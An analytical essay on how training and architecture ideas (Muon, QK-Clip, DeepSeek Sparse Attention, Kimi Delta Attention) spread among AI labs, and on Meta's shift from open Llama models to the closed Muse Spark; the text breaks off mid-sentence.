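In July 2025 Moonshot's researchers used Muon to train Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for each token. They had to add another fix (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025, *Kimi K2*) because the largest attention scores tend to keep growing in models trained with Muon. Softmax then gives almost all the weight to a single token, and training becomes unstable. The usual symptom is a loss spike, a sudden jump that can force engineers to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

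The fix, QK-Clip, shrinks the matrices that produce queries and keys whenever the largest attention score after an update is over a limit. If the limit were 100 and the largest score 400, halving both matrices would bring the score down to 100, because the score is the product of a query and a key. Moonshot called Muon with this addition MuonClip. According to *Kimi K2*, the model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

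Muon is the clearest case of proof at scale, a public demonstration that an idea works in a very large training run. The idea was easy to learn, since anyone could read Jordan's post in an afternoon and the code for the Newton-Schulz step is about ten lines long, but other laboratories lacked a reason to risk a large run on it. Multiplying active weights by tokens gives a rough measure of a run's size, and by that measure K2 was about 8,500 times as large as the largest of Moonshot's scaling experiments and about 90% as large as DeepSeek-V3. Going by DeepSeek's costs, a team testing Muon at that size on its own would have had to risk about $5 million and two months of its chips, and would probably have hit the growing weights, the uneven steps and the growing attention scores one after another.

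Other companies soon adopted Muon. Zhipu, also Chinese, trained GLM-5 with it, and the American company Arcee used it to train Trinity Large. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites both Jordan and Kimi K2. DeepSeek, whose architecture Moonshot used in its first test of Muon, released a model trained with Muon in 2026. PyTorch, the software library most laboratories use for training, now includes Muon and offers Moonshot's scaling as an option alongside Jordan's.

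The fixes don't always work as well in other models. *Motif 3* (2026) also used Muon and took QK-Clip from Moonshot. In its preliminary experiments, the rule kept shrinking the shared key matrix faster than training could restore it, until the key weights were close to zero.

Amsel and Zhang, two of the researchers who have worked on Muon's cost, point out that Moonshot was also lucky in its circumstances. Amsel, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dion3*, list three:

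- The versions of PyTorch and Megatron-LM (Nvidia's training software) current at the time happened to store the optimizer's data in a way that kept most matrices whole on one chip. Later versions dropped it.
- K2 has only one layer without experts, so nearly all its matrices are small, and small matrices are cheap for Muon.
- Moonshot divided the model among its chips by layers and by experts, which spread Muon's work with little communication.

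A laboratory whose models have large dense layers, or whose software cuts matrices into slices, would learn less from K2's success. One run also can't show how AdamW would have done at the same size.

### How much computation Muon saves

Moonshot's figure of 52% is the one people quote, and it is a good deal less certain than it sounds. In Moonshot's fitted curves the loss falls very slowly as computation grows:

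Muon: loss = 2.506·C^(−0.052)

AdamW: loss = 2.608·C^(−0.054)

Here C is the amount of computation. Halving C raises the loss by less than 4%, so a small difference in loss between two optimizers means a large difference in computation. If someone could tune AdamW to a loss 1% lower, Muon's saving would fall from 48% to about 37%. This illustrates Jordan's worry about badly tuned baselines, although Liu and colleagues searched carefully for AdamW's best settings.

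AdamW's curve is also slightly steeper, which would make the gap narrow as runs get bigger. If the curves held up to a run the size of K2, the saving would be about 26%, but the exponents are rounded to three decimals, and that alone could put the figure anywhere from about 10% to 40%. An extrapolation that long deserves little confidence, but the experiments give no reason to expect the full 48% in a trillion-weight model.

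The American company Essential AI ran its own tests of Muon, described in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), and looked at training time as well as total computation. A laboratory can finish a run sooner by splitting a larger batch across more chips, but past a certain size, larger batches waste tokens because the gradient is already accurate enough. Essential AI trained models of 100 million to 4 billion weights with batches of up to 16 million tokens. Muon needed 10% to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same loss, and its advantage held steady or grew as the batches got larger. Essential AI also found that settings tuned on a small model carried over to larger ones under Muon, which greatly reduces trial and error.

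The figures of 10–15% and 48% conflict less than they seem to. Essential AI kept each model's size fixed and counted tokens, while Moonshot increased model size and token count together, as a laboratory with a larger budget would. *Muon* (2025) separately tested Muon with latent attention and mixture of experts. It agreed with Moonshot, finding that Muon needed 48% to 52% of AdamW's computation, but it also used Moonshot's scaling rule.

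Studies disagree about how Muon compares with AdamW at large batch sizes. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) tested both on a language model with 320 million weights. Muon was ahead at small and moderate batch sizes, but AdamW closed the gap at the largest. Essential AI's result is stronger evidence, because its experiments covered more models and more data, while this test was meant only to check the paper's theory.

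Muon may not be the best optimizer of its kind. *What really matters in matrix-whitening optimizers?* compares separately tuned optimizers on the same data and network, and finds that SOAP, a relative of Muon, made the most progress per step. The paper attributes the difference to variance adaptation, the division by past squared gradients that AdamW does and Muon leaves out. NorMuon, a popular variant of Muon that is now part of the speedrun record, restores some of this adaptation by adjusting the step for each neuron.

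### The cost of each step

Muon needs fewer steps than AdamW, but each step takes longer. AdamW does a few operations per weight, while Muon does 15 matrix multiplications for every matrix. For a square matrix, the number of operations in each multiplication grows with the cube of the matrix's width.

Jordan estimated the extra arithmetic as T·m/B, where T is the number of Newton-Schulz steps, m the width of the model and B the number of tokens in a batch. For Llama 3.1 405B, with a width of 16,384 and batches of 16 million tokens, that is 5 × 16,384 / 16,000,000, or 0.5%. The measured share of training time is higher. According to *Gram Newton-Schulz*, the Newton-Schulz steps take between 2% and 17% of the total, depending on the batch size and number of chips. Much of the difference comes from communication, because chips usually hold slices of a matrix and have to collect them before Muon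 can start. Mixture of experts also raises the share, because it cuts the model's own computation but not the number of weights to update.

A group of university and industry researchers has brought the cost down in several ways:

1. Polar Express, from the Simons Foundation's Flatiron Institute, replaces Jordan's fixed polynomial with the best possible one for each step, so the same number of steps gives a more accurate result.
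2. Gram Newton-Schulz does most of the work on X·Xᵀ, which is a small square matrix even when X is long and thin. The answer is the same, and for a trillion-weight model like K2 it cuts the optimizer's time by up to half.
3. Dion3 processes only some of the rows at each step and keeps track of the rest for later. Amsel and colleagues measured Muon's step at 26 times the length of AdamW's on a model with 7 billion weights, and reduced it to four times with all their improvements together. The loss was as good as Muon's or better.

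Some problems with Muon are unrelated to speed. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) describes a side effect in the part of the model where DeepSeek's balancing method is supposed to keep the experts evenly loaded.

### Whether closed laboratories use it

OpenAI did not name the optimizer in the gpt-oss model card. Claims that the leading closed laboratories train with Muon are based on reports and inference.

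The best report comes from Noah Amsel, who helped invent Polar Express. He told the Simons Foundation that Microsoft Research uses it and that it is in larger "frontier-scale" language models. The first claim is well supported, since Amsel and some of his co-authors did the Dion3 work at Microsoft Research, but it concerns a research division and not Microsoft's products. Amsel named no company for the second claim, and DeepSeek's model would fit his description, so it isn't evidence about closed laboratories in particular.

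The Simons Foundation describes Jordan, Muon's inventor, as now a researcher at OpenAI. OpenAI has therefore probably tried Muon, but it may not have trained a flagship model with it. If OpenAI does use Muon, the idea more likely came from Jordan than from Moonshot's paper, though Moonshot's runs would have made it easier to argue for the switch inside the company.

Google had a head start from an older line of work. In 2018 its researchers published Shampoo, an optimizer that also treats weights as matrices. For a gradient G, it keeps running totals of G·Gᵀ and Gᵀ·G and uses them to rescale the gradient from both sides. Without the running totals, the update becomes

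(G·Gᵀ)^(−1/4) · G · (Gᵀ·G)^(−1/4)

Each side multiplies a singular value s by s^(−1/2), so every singular value becomes s^(−1/2)·s·s^(−1/2) = 1. This is Muon's update without the momentum. Essential AI also showed that Shampoo and SOAP reduce to Muon under simplifying assumptions.

In its 2024 report on Gemini 1.5, Google disclosed that it had trained the smaller Flash model with higher-order preconditioned methods, the family that includes Shampoo. Google was therefore using a relative of Muon in a closed model before the speedrun record. In 2023, Meta published software for running Shampoo on many chips. Muon would have been a less compute-intensive version of something these two companies already had, and they would have learned less from Moonshot's proof at scale than Arcee or Zhipu did.

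Moonshot's paper suggests a way to look for Muon in released weights. Liu and colleagues measured how evenly the singular values of each weight matrix were spread, and the spread was more even with Muon than with AdamW in over 90% of the matrices. Anyone could run the same measurement on gpt-oss. But Moonshot compared two models that differed only in their optimizer, and OpenAI has not released an otherwise identical version of gpt-oss trained with AdamW, so an even spread could also come from its data or architecture.

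## Sparse and linear attention passed among Chinese laboratories

Chinese companies that release open weights usually name the rivals whose methods they borrow, so readers can tell when an idea moved from one laboratory to another. Two good recent examples are DeepSeek's and Moonshot AI's methods for reducing the computation that attention needs on long texts, published about a month apart in autumn 2025.

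### Why attention costs grow with the square of the text

Attention compares each token's query with the keys of that token and every token before it. A text of L tokens therefore takes L(L+1)/2 comparisons in each head of each layer, or about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens, 2 million for 2,000 and 8.2 billion for 128,000. Doubling the text roughly quadruples this work, but only doubles the work in the rest of the network, which handles tokens one at a time.

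Even with a key-value cache, the model has to compare each new query with every stored key. Grouped-query and latent attention shrink the cache but don't reduce the number of comparisons per head. These comparisons mattered less when people used models for short conversations. Models that reason for tens of thousands of tokens, or work as agents that read files and web pages, spend much more of their time on long texts.

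### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

DeepSeek introduced its solution in an experimental model, V3.2-Exp, in September 2025 and described it in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). For each new token, DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) works like this:

1. A small extra network, the "lightning indexer", gives every earlier token a relevance score.
2. The model keeps the 2,048 earlier tokens with the highest scores.
3. The usual latent attention runs on those tokens only.

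The score of an earlier token is

Σ wⱼ · max(0, qⱼ·k)

where k is a short key for the earlier token, and qⱼ and wⱼ are the new token's query and weight in the indexer's head j. The indexer is cheap because it has few heads and can use 8-bit numbers.

DeepSeek added the indexer to a finished model instead of training a new one. For 1,000 steps it froze the rest of the network and trained the indexer to predict the full model's attention to each earlier token. Then it turned on token selection and trained the whole network on 944 billion tokens, about 6% as many as in V3's pretraining.

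On a text of 128,000 tokens, the selection cuts the comparisons in each main attention head from 8.2 billion to about 260 million, a 31-fold reduction. But *GLM-5* (2026), a report by Zhipu and Tsinghua University, puts the reduction in attention computation at only 1.5 to 2 times for long texts. The indexer is presumably a large part of the reason, since it still scores every earlier token and its computation grows with the square of the length. DSA also does not shrink the cache, because a later query might select any stored token.

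The loss of quality seems small. DeepSeek gave the sparse model and its predecessor the same post-training, and they scored similarly. In November 2025 the two were nearly level on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers, and the sparse model scored four points higher on an outside test of questions about long documents.

### Zhipu's adoption of DSA

Zhipu used DSA in GLM-5, a model with 744 billion weights released in February 2026, and credited DeepSeek as the source. After the warm-up, it adapted the model with only 20 billion tokens, a forty-seventh as many as DeepSeek used. On four tests of finding information in texts of 128,000 tokens, the sparse version scored higher than the original on two (97.0 against 95.5, and 86.0 against 79.7), lower on one (63.0 against 66.3), and the same on one.

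Before settling on DSA, Zhipu tried other designs on an older model with 9 billion weights. It replaced half the attention layers with a kind that needs less computation and trained each version on another 190 billion tokens. On RULER, a long-text benchmark, the original model scored 75.3 at 128,000 tokens. Alternating full attention with sliding windows lowered the score to 44.9. Using an automatic search to choose which layers to convert recovered most of the loss, with a score of 69.6. Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, scored 64.0, and Zhipu's simplified version of it scored 67.0.

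Zhipu concluded that DSA, unlike these methods, is "lossless by construction". That claim is too strong, because DSA can reach any earlier token but ignores all but 2,048 of them, and GLM-5 lost three points on one test. The comparison also favours DSA, which keeps the original attention weights and changes only which tokens they apply to. Linear attention replaces the mechanism, and a model trained with full attention may adapt badly to it.

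Zhipu also had to modify the latent attention it took from DeepSeek. In Zhipu's tests, latent attention did worse than grouped-query attention when combined with Muon, which Zhipu was already using for training, with a coding score of 33.5 against 38.5. Applying Muon to each head's matrices separately raised the score to 36.7. Zhipu then cut the number of heads by a third, because DeepSeek had chosen its number to suit the H800 chip. A company without its own researchers could have copied the published design and got a worse model.

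### Kimi Delta Attention

Moonshot AI chose linear attention, which replaces the growing list of keys and values with a summary of fixed size. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, October 30, 2025) described the company's version, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA).

Each head keeps a table S of 128 by 128 numbers, which links keys to values. The simplest form of linear attention adds every new pair to the table and reads it with a query:

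S ← S + k·vᵀ and output = Sᵀ·q

The cost per token stays the same however long the text is, so the total grows in proportion to length. But the table never forgets, and old entries blur the new ones. An earlier design called DeltaNet first looks up what the table already holds for the key and then writes only the difference. Gated DeltaNet also shrinks the whole table a little at each step, by one factor per head. KDA gives each of the 128 rows its own factor:

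S′ = D·S

S ← S′ + β·k·(v − S′ᵀ·k)ᵀ

D holds the 128 forgetting factors, which the model computes afresh for every token, and β sets how strongly it writes.

Suppose a key points to a single row, and one entry in that row is 10. A forgetting factor of 0.9 shrinks the entry to 9. If the new value is 12, the difference is 3, and with β at 0.5 the model adds 1.5 and stores 10.5. A row loses half its contents in about seven tokens at a constant factor of 0.9, and in nearly 700 at 0.999. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes that KDA reduces to Gated DeltaNet if all the factors in a head are equal.

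A layer with 64 heads would store about a million numbers in its tables, however long the text is. DeepSeek's latent cache stores 576 numbers per token, so it passes a million after about 1,800 tokens.

A fixed-size table can't hold a long text exactly, so linear models do badly at tasks such as repeating a random sequence backwards. Moonshot therefore kept one layer of full latent attention for every three layers of KDA. The hybrid reduces the cache by up to 75%, as one would expect if three quarters of the layers stop using it, and generates text up to six times as fast with a million tokens in context. Computation in the full-attention layers still grows with the square of the text's length, so the hybrid only postpones the problem.

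More surprisingly, Zhang and colleagues reported a gain in quality. They trained three versions of a model with 48 billion weights on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge test, the KDA hybrid scored 51.0, a Gated DeltaNet hybrid 47.9 and full attention 47.2. Their average scores on several tests of long texts were 54.5, 51.2 and 52.2 respectively. The Gated DeltaNet version beat the KDA version by about three points on one coding test.

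Some of the gain came from parts that the full-attention model lacked. In a smaller experiment, perplexity was 5.77 with full attention and 5.65 with the KDA hybrid, but the hybrid's perplexity rose to 5.70 when Moonshot removed a small convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens. With 15 KDA layers for each full-attention layer, it rose to 5.82, worse than full attention alone.

The best outside check came a year later, when *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reported that switching from Gated DeltaNet to KDA raised mathematics scores by two to six points and MMLU-Pro by five in models with 5 to 15 billion weights. These experiments support Moonshot's case for separate forgetting factors, but they don't test whether the hybrid beats full attention.

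### From DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K3

The table counts calendar months from the publication of an idea to the release of a model that used it.

| Idea | Published | Reused in | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3's overall design | DeepSeek, December 2024 | Moonshot's Moonlight, February 2025 | 2 |
| The same | The same | Moonshot's Kimi K2, July 2025 | 7 |
| DSA | DeepSeek, September 2025 | Zhipu's GLM-5, February 2026 | 5 |
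| KDA | Moonshot, October 2025 | Moonshot's own Kimi K3, July 2026 | 9 |
| Kimi K2's smaller number of heads | Moonshot, July 2025 | A.X K2, August 2026 | 13 |
| KDA | Moonshot, October 2025 | AliceAI, November 2026 | 13 |

These intervals overstate how long a borrower took to notice an idea, because training and testing come before a release. They also don't show who talked to whom before publication.

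*A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes Kimi K2 as a scaled-up DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot had tried V3's design on the much smaller Moonlight within two months of V3's release, so it knew the architecture well when it decided to train a model with a trillion weights. It also changed the design, including by halving the number of attention heads from 128 to 64. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a South Korean model, cites Moonshot's findings as the reason for its own 64 heads.

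Kimi K3 shows how long a new attention design takes to go from a 48-billion-weight test to a flagship, though Moonshot invented KDA itself rather than borrowing it from a rival. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, 58 times as many as the test model, and Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls it essentially a production version of Kimi Linear. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* counted 69 layers with KDA and 24 with latent attention in K3's published configuration. Like Kimi Linear, K3 has no rotary embeddings, because KDA's forgetting already indicates roughly how long ago a token appeared. It therefore doesn't need YaRN to read long texts.

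According to *Kimi K3* (2026), the model gets about 2.5 times as much capability as K2 from the same amount of computation. Moonshot credits this gain to KDA together with changes to the experts, the connections between layers, the data and the training recipe, so KDA's own share is unknown.

K3 also takes its latent attention from DeepSeek, and its compressed experts are essentially those of Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra, in Raschka's reading. Moonshot started from DeepSeek's method of balancing experts, which adjusts biases by fixed amounts and can lag behind sudden changes in load. Moonshot now calculates the biases directly from the distribution of routing scores, as *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains, and DeepSeek can adopt the improved version.

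KDA goes back to Western research. Songlin Yang, then at MIT, published Gated DeltaNet with two Nvidia researchers in December 2024, and he also co-authored *Kimi Linear*. Alibaba had already used Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3-Next in September 2025, in the same three-to-one mix, and it brought the method to its main Qwen line in February 2026.

The Chinese company MiniMax, however, abandoned linear attention after using it in its M1 model. Its M2.5 model of February 2026 uses plain grouped-query attention.

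### Why rivals publish

Lambert (2026), in *How open model ecosystems compound*, cites two studies that put research and development at about 80% of the computation behind a leading model, with wide error bars. If so, a company that could skip a quarter of its experiments because a rival had published the results would use a fifth less computation. Lambert thinks the detailed reports from Chinese laboratories save computation in this way. Zhipu's experience with DSA is an example, because DeepSeek had already shown that converting a model to DSA works with 671 billion weights.

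Lambert notes that companies often improve open tools without releasing the improved versions, and that nobody has published a complete recipe for large-scale reinforcement learning on mixture-of-experts models.

Recruitment and reputation give a company a reason to publish its own research. Shared savings alone don't, because a company could get them by only reading what others publish. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company lost nothing by publishing, that engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work, and that openness attracts people to the company. He also argued that secrecy would give only a temporary advantage, so the company's protection was the skill of its team. Founders have reason to describe their strategy generously, but his point about recruitment fits the evidence that publishing helps researchers get hired.

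Chips are scarce in China because of American export controls. In its release notice, which the news site Wallstreetcn carried as *Kimi K3开放日* ("Kimi K3 Open Day"), Moonshot wrote that it had built K3 with far from plentiful computing power. It released its KDA software and its system for communication between experts, and hoped they would help others train their next models. After K3's launch, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions because it was short of chips. A company that can't serve all its customers loses less than usual when other firms run its model.

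Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, tested the link with export controls. Around major American policy announcements, developers made more copies of language-model code repositories to work on, and the increase was about 12 times as large for Chinese repositories as for American ones (0.143 against 0.012 extra copies per repository each week). Chinese research also shifted towards efficiency after the 2022 controls. The study shows only an association, and Chinese policy already favoured open source before the controls, so they may have strengthened an existing trend.

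### Blast furnaces and collective invention

*Collective Invention* (1983), by the economic historian Robert Allen, describes an older case of rivals sharing methods. Between the 1850s and the 1870s, ironmakers in the Cleveland district of north-east England raised the height of their blast furnaces from about 50 feet to 80 or more, and the temperature of the air they blew in from about 600°F to 1,400°F. Both changes saved fuel. Each firm that built a new furnace told others how it performed, in conversation and in papers for engineering societies, and the next firm to build went a little further.

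Allen offered several explanations. Engineers wanted a professional reputation. So many people knew how a furnace performed that secrecy would have been expensive. Some firms also owned local ore, which became more valuable as the whole district's costs fell. The first explanation applies almost unchanged to Chinese AI companies, where each firm also starts from the previous firm's result.

The comparison fails on cost. Cleveland's firms experimented on furnaces they were building anyway, so the knowledge they gave away had cost them little extra. If Lambert's figure is right, AI companies use most of their computation for experiments, so those that publish the results give away what most of that computation produced.

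Secrecy is also practical in AI, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have shown. They can read every Chinese report without publishing anything in return, whereas Allen's ironmakers mostly learned from firms that were also learning from them. DeepSeek and Moonshot own no asset comparable to the ironmakers' ore. Alibaba has something closer, because it sells cloud computing and gains when cheaper models increase demand for it.

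### What the closed laboratories had

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have disclosed using DSA or KDA in a closed model. Lambert expects them to gain less than the Chinese companies do, since the three are some months ahead and may already have tried the same ideas.

Published work on sparse attention supports him. OpenAI's Sparse Transformer of 2019 let each token attend to a fixed pattern of earlier tokens, and GPT-3 used a related pattern. Google's Routing Transformer of 2020 chose tokens by content, grouping similar queries and keys and comparing only those in the same group. Google had therefore published the central idea of DSA five years before DeepSeek used it. DeepSeek added an indexer that uses little compute and that a laboratory can attach to a finished model, along with evidence that it works at 671 billion weights.

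In February 2024, 20 months before *Kimi Linear*, Google researchers published Griffin, which closely resembles Moonshot's hybrid but doesn't use the delta rule. Griffin combines layers that keep a fixed-size running summary with layers of attention over a short window. Google released a small open-weight model built on it soon afterwards. In the same month as the Griffin paper, Google announced Gemini 1.5, with a context of up to a million tokens, but didn't explain how it kept the computation for such long texts manageable. Google may have used something like Griffin, or it may have had enough chips to run full attention.

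DeepSeek seems to have suspected that closed laboratories had solved the problem. In its December 2025 report, it listed reliance on ordinary attention as one reason open models were falling further behind closed ones, but it gave no evidence about what closed models used instead.

Adoption of DSA would be especially hard for outsiders to detect because, unlike latent attention, it can be added to a model that has already been trained. A closed laboratory could add it between two versions of the same model, with as little extra training as Zhipu needed.

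The study by Jin and colleagues gives another reason not to infer much when a laboratory doesn't credit Chinese work. American patents often refer to Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never to Qwen or DeepSeek, even though researchers at American companies discuss the Chinese models in their papers. The study suggests that legal review and political caution keep the Chinese names out of patents. The patents concern models, not training methods, but the same caution could keep a laboratory from crediting DeepSeek for an attention design.

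## Closed models built with open ones: Meta and Harvey

Meta released the weights of its Llama models from 2023 to 2025. In April 2026 it launched a closed model, Muse Spark, which it reportedly trained with the help of open models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. Other companies, such as the legal software maker Harvey, build private products directly on weights they have downloaded.

### The "No Moat" memo

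In May 2023 someone shared an internal Google document on a public chat server, and the analyst firm SemiAnalysis republished it as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023). Fortune (2023) identified the writer as Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer. Sernau argued that neither company had a moat, meaning a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out, because volunteers and university teams were improving open models faster than Google or OpenAI could improve their own.

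His main evidence was what happened after Meta announced LLaMA, its first model of that name, on February 24, 2023. Meta did not release the weights to the public, but someone leaked them about a week later. By March 12 a programmer had the model running on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. The next day Stanford University released Alpaca, a version that follows instructions, and on March 19 a group of universities released Vicuna, a chatbot trained for $300.

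Sernau put much of this down to low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Microsoft researchers had published in 2021. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a weight matrix W. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + A·B

A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 16.8 million numbers. If LoRA represents the update to that matrix as the product of a 4,096-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-4,096 matrix, training adjusts only 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer. People can share the small update without the model, and others can add their own updates on top. One volunteer used LoRA to repeat Alpaca's training within hours on a single gaming graphics card, which he could do only because he had the weights.

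Sernau thought Meta was the clear winner. Most outsiders were building on its architecture, so it could put their improvements straight into its products. He called this "an entire planet's worth of free labor".

Patel and Ahmad wrote that they and the other researchers they had asked disagreed with the memo. Some of Sernau's evidence was thin. The claim that Vicuna matched Google's chatbot relied on GPT-4 as the judge, a method he called suspect. He also wrote that more than half the time, users either preferred Koala, another small open model, to ChatGPT or had no preference, which counts every tie in Koala's favour.

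He was right that Meta could use outsiders' work. Within months, its Code Llama model used the frequency-aware scaling of rotary embeddings that a hobbyist had posted on Reddit. This was one technique in an open-weight model, far less than the planet's worth of labour he described, but it cost Meta nothing to develop.

Sernau also urged Google to publish the weights of its own small models. Google began doing so in 2024 with a family called Gemma, though possibly not because of the memo. Meta reportedly used Gemma, as described below.

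### Zuckerberg's case for openness

Some of Meta's researchers reasoned much as Sernau did. According to Fortune (2024), chief AI scientist Yann LeCun and research head Joelle Pineau pressed for a wide release of Llama 2 because they believed openness would improve the model faster and at lower cost.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's CEO, made the case for open models in a July 2024 post called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", which Siegler, a technology columnist, describes as a call to rally the industry around Llama. Zuckerberg didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed AI the way Meta's apps depend on Apple's phones. He expected outside developers to build tools and cheaper chips around Llama, and pointed out that Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its server designs, because suppliers then standardised on them.

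He also argued that Meta lost little by giving its models away, because competition was too close for any single model to give it a large lead for long, and because selling access to models wasn't its business. The second reason was the weak one, since it depended on Meta's business as it was in 2024. A company that starts selling access to a model does lose something when customers can download the same model for free.

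### DeepSeek and Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, four months after DeepSeek-V3. The claim that DeepSeek changed Llama 4's design originated with The Information, a technology news site. In January 2025 it reported that Meta had set up four teams to study DeepSeek. Two looked at how DeepSeek had cut the cost of training and running its models, one at what data it might have used, and one at whether to restructure Meta's models to resemble DeepSeek's. Shortly before the release, The Information reported that at least one version of Llama 4 would borrow from DeepSeek and use mixture of experts. Both reports cited unnamed sources.

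Zuckerberg told investors at the end of January that DeepSeek had done several new things that Meta was still digesting, and that Meta hoped to implement some of its advances. He didn't say which ones. On the same call, he said that the small version of Llama 4 had already finished pretraining. DeepSeek's V3 was only a month old, so it is very unlikely to have shaped that model's architecture unless Meta started the model again. DeepSeek's earlier paper on mixture of experts was a year old and could have influenced it.

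The finished models look less like DeepSeek's than the reports suggest. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion weights and uses 17 billion for each token. In its expert layers, every token goes to a shared expert and to one of 128 ordinary ones, while V3 picks eight of 256. This gives Maverick's router 128 possible choices per layer, compared with about 410 trillion for V3's. The models' configuration files also show that each of Maverick's experts is four times as wide as each of V3's. Meta therefore did not adopt the main idea in DeepSeek's design, which was to split the layer into many small experts.

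Google's Switch Transformer had already sent each token to a single expert. Llama 4's shared expert looks like DeepSeek's, and ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* groups Llama 4 with DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 on that point, but DeepSeek had credited Microsoft with the prototype. Meta could also have found the general mixture-of-experts approach in an open model that the French company Mistral released in 2023. Meta kept its own grouped-query design for attention.

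Meta is more likely to have borrowed 8-bit training. A few months after the V3 report described the method, Meta announced that it had used 8-bit numbers to pretrain Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. But Meta didn't say when it made the switch, and it could have done so without DeepSeek's example. The evidence suggests that Meta studied DeepSeek closely late in the Llama 4 project, but it doesn't show that Meta copied DeepSeek.

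Whatever Meta learned didn't make Llama 4 a success. According to Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, critics widely panned the model, and Meta later admitted boosting its benchmark scores with specialised versions it hadn't released.

### What Bloomberg reported about Avocado

Zuckerberg responded by rebuilding his AI organisation. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. Siegler, citing a New York Times report, writes that in July Wang and other leaders of the new laboratory discussed abandoning Behemoth. Later that month Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, read this as a sign that the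 company might scale back its openness.

On December 10, 2025, Bloomberg reported that Meta was working on a model codenamed Avocado, due in the spring, which it might keep closed and sell access to. The Los Angeles Times reprinted the story as *Inside Meta's gamble on monetizable AI tech* (Wagner and Griffin, 2025). People familiar with the project said a group called TBD Lab was training Avocado by "distilling from rival models", including Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen.

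Gao and Chen, in *Meta's next AI model, 'Avocado,' signals shift to closed development*, retold this sentence as saying that the project had drawn on OpenAI's "proprietary systems". That is almost certainly a mistake, because Wagner and Griffin's own text names gpt-oss, as do the summaries in The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado* and Sing Tao Headline's *Meta新AI模型传「闭源」 朱克伯格亲自指挥 训练工具包括通义千问* (2025). The difference matters because OpenAI's terms forbid customers to train competing models on the output of its closed models, while the licence of gpt-oss allows it.

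The evidence that Meta adopted open models is a report from a careful news organisation, citing several unnamed insiders. It is unclear from the report how much of the training data came from the three models or how Meta used them. The models could have written examples for Avocado to learn from, or graded and cleaned text that Meta already had.

One likely reason Meta learned from such small models is that it had never released a reasoning model and needed examples of long chains of thought. OpenAI's closed models show users only summaries of their reasoning, but anyone who runs gpt-oss or a Qwen reasoning model can read the whole chain. Whoever holds the weights can also record the probability the model gave to every possible next token, which carries more information than the text alone. Meta would have found these probabilities harder to use, because the three model families split text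 into tokens differently. Bloomberg's sources didn't explain Meta's choice, so this is inference from what open models offer.

Sing Tao Headline adds that using Qwen marked a change of attitude for Zuckerberg, who had worried in January 2025 that Chinese state censorship might affect Chinese models. It reports that managers had told some staff to stop discussing open source and Llama in public while Meta reconsidered whether the investment still made sense.

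### The closed release of Muse Spark

Meta launched Muse Spark on April 8, 2026. Its timing, closed release and development under Wang all fit Bloomberg's description of Avocado, so the two are very probably the same model. At first, Muse Spark was available only in Meta's products, except to a few partners who got private access for their software. Kahn pointed out that this made it more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. On Meta's own tests, it was competitive with the leading models but did not beat them overall. For example, it scored 89.5% on a set of very hard science questions, compared with 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

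*Life After Llama* notes that Meta did not disclose the model's size, architecture, training data or methods. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) doesn't mention Gemma, gpt-oss or Qwen. It credits nine months of work on architecture, optimization and data curation, and reports that the new recipe needs less than a tenth of Llama 4 Maverick's computation to reach the same capability. To measure this, Meta trained a series of small models, fitted a curve to their results, and compared the operations needed to reach a given level of performance.

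A tenfold gain in a year is large compared with the roughly fourfold that Amodei had guessed for the industry as a whole, or the 2.5-fold that Moonshot reported between Kimi K2 and K3. The most likely explanation is that Maverick was well behind what other companies could already do. A company in that position has the most to gain from published methods, which by then included Muon, finely split experts and the corrections to GRPO. But Meta had also offered researchers at rival laboratories pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars, and the recruits would have brought their own knowledge. The post doesn't show how much of the gain came from published methods and how much from the recruits.

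If Meta did train on text written by outside models, its efficiency figure would also be slightly too favorable, because it counts the operations Meta used for training but not those Google, OpenAI and Alibaba used to train the models that wrote the text.

The post's discussion of reinforcement learning resembles OpenAI's announcement of o1. It shows accuracy rising steadily with more training but doesn't name the algorithm, though it describes one technique, a penalty on thinking time. On some tests, including the AIME mathematics contest, the model first improved by thinking longer. The penalty then pushed it to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens. After that, its solutions grew longer again and its scores rose further.

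Meta and its executives have given several reasons for keeping the model closed:

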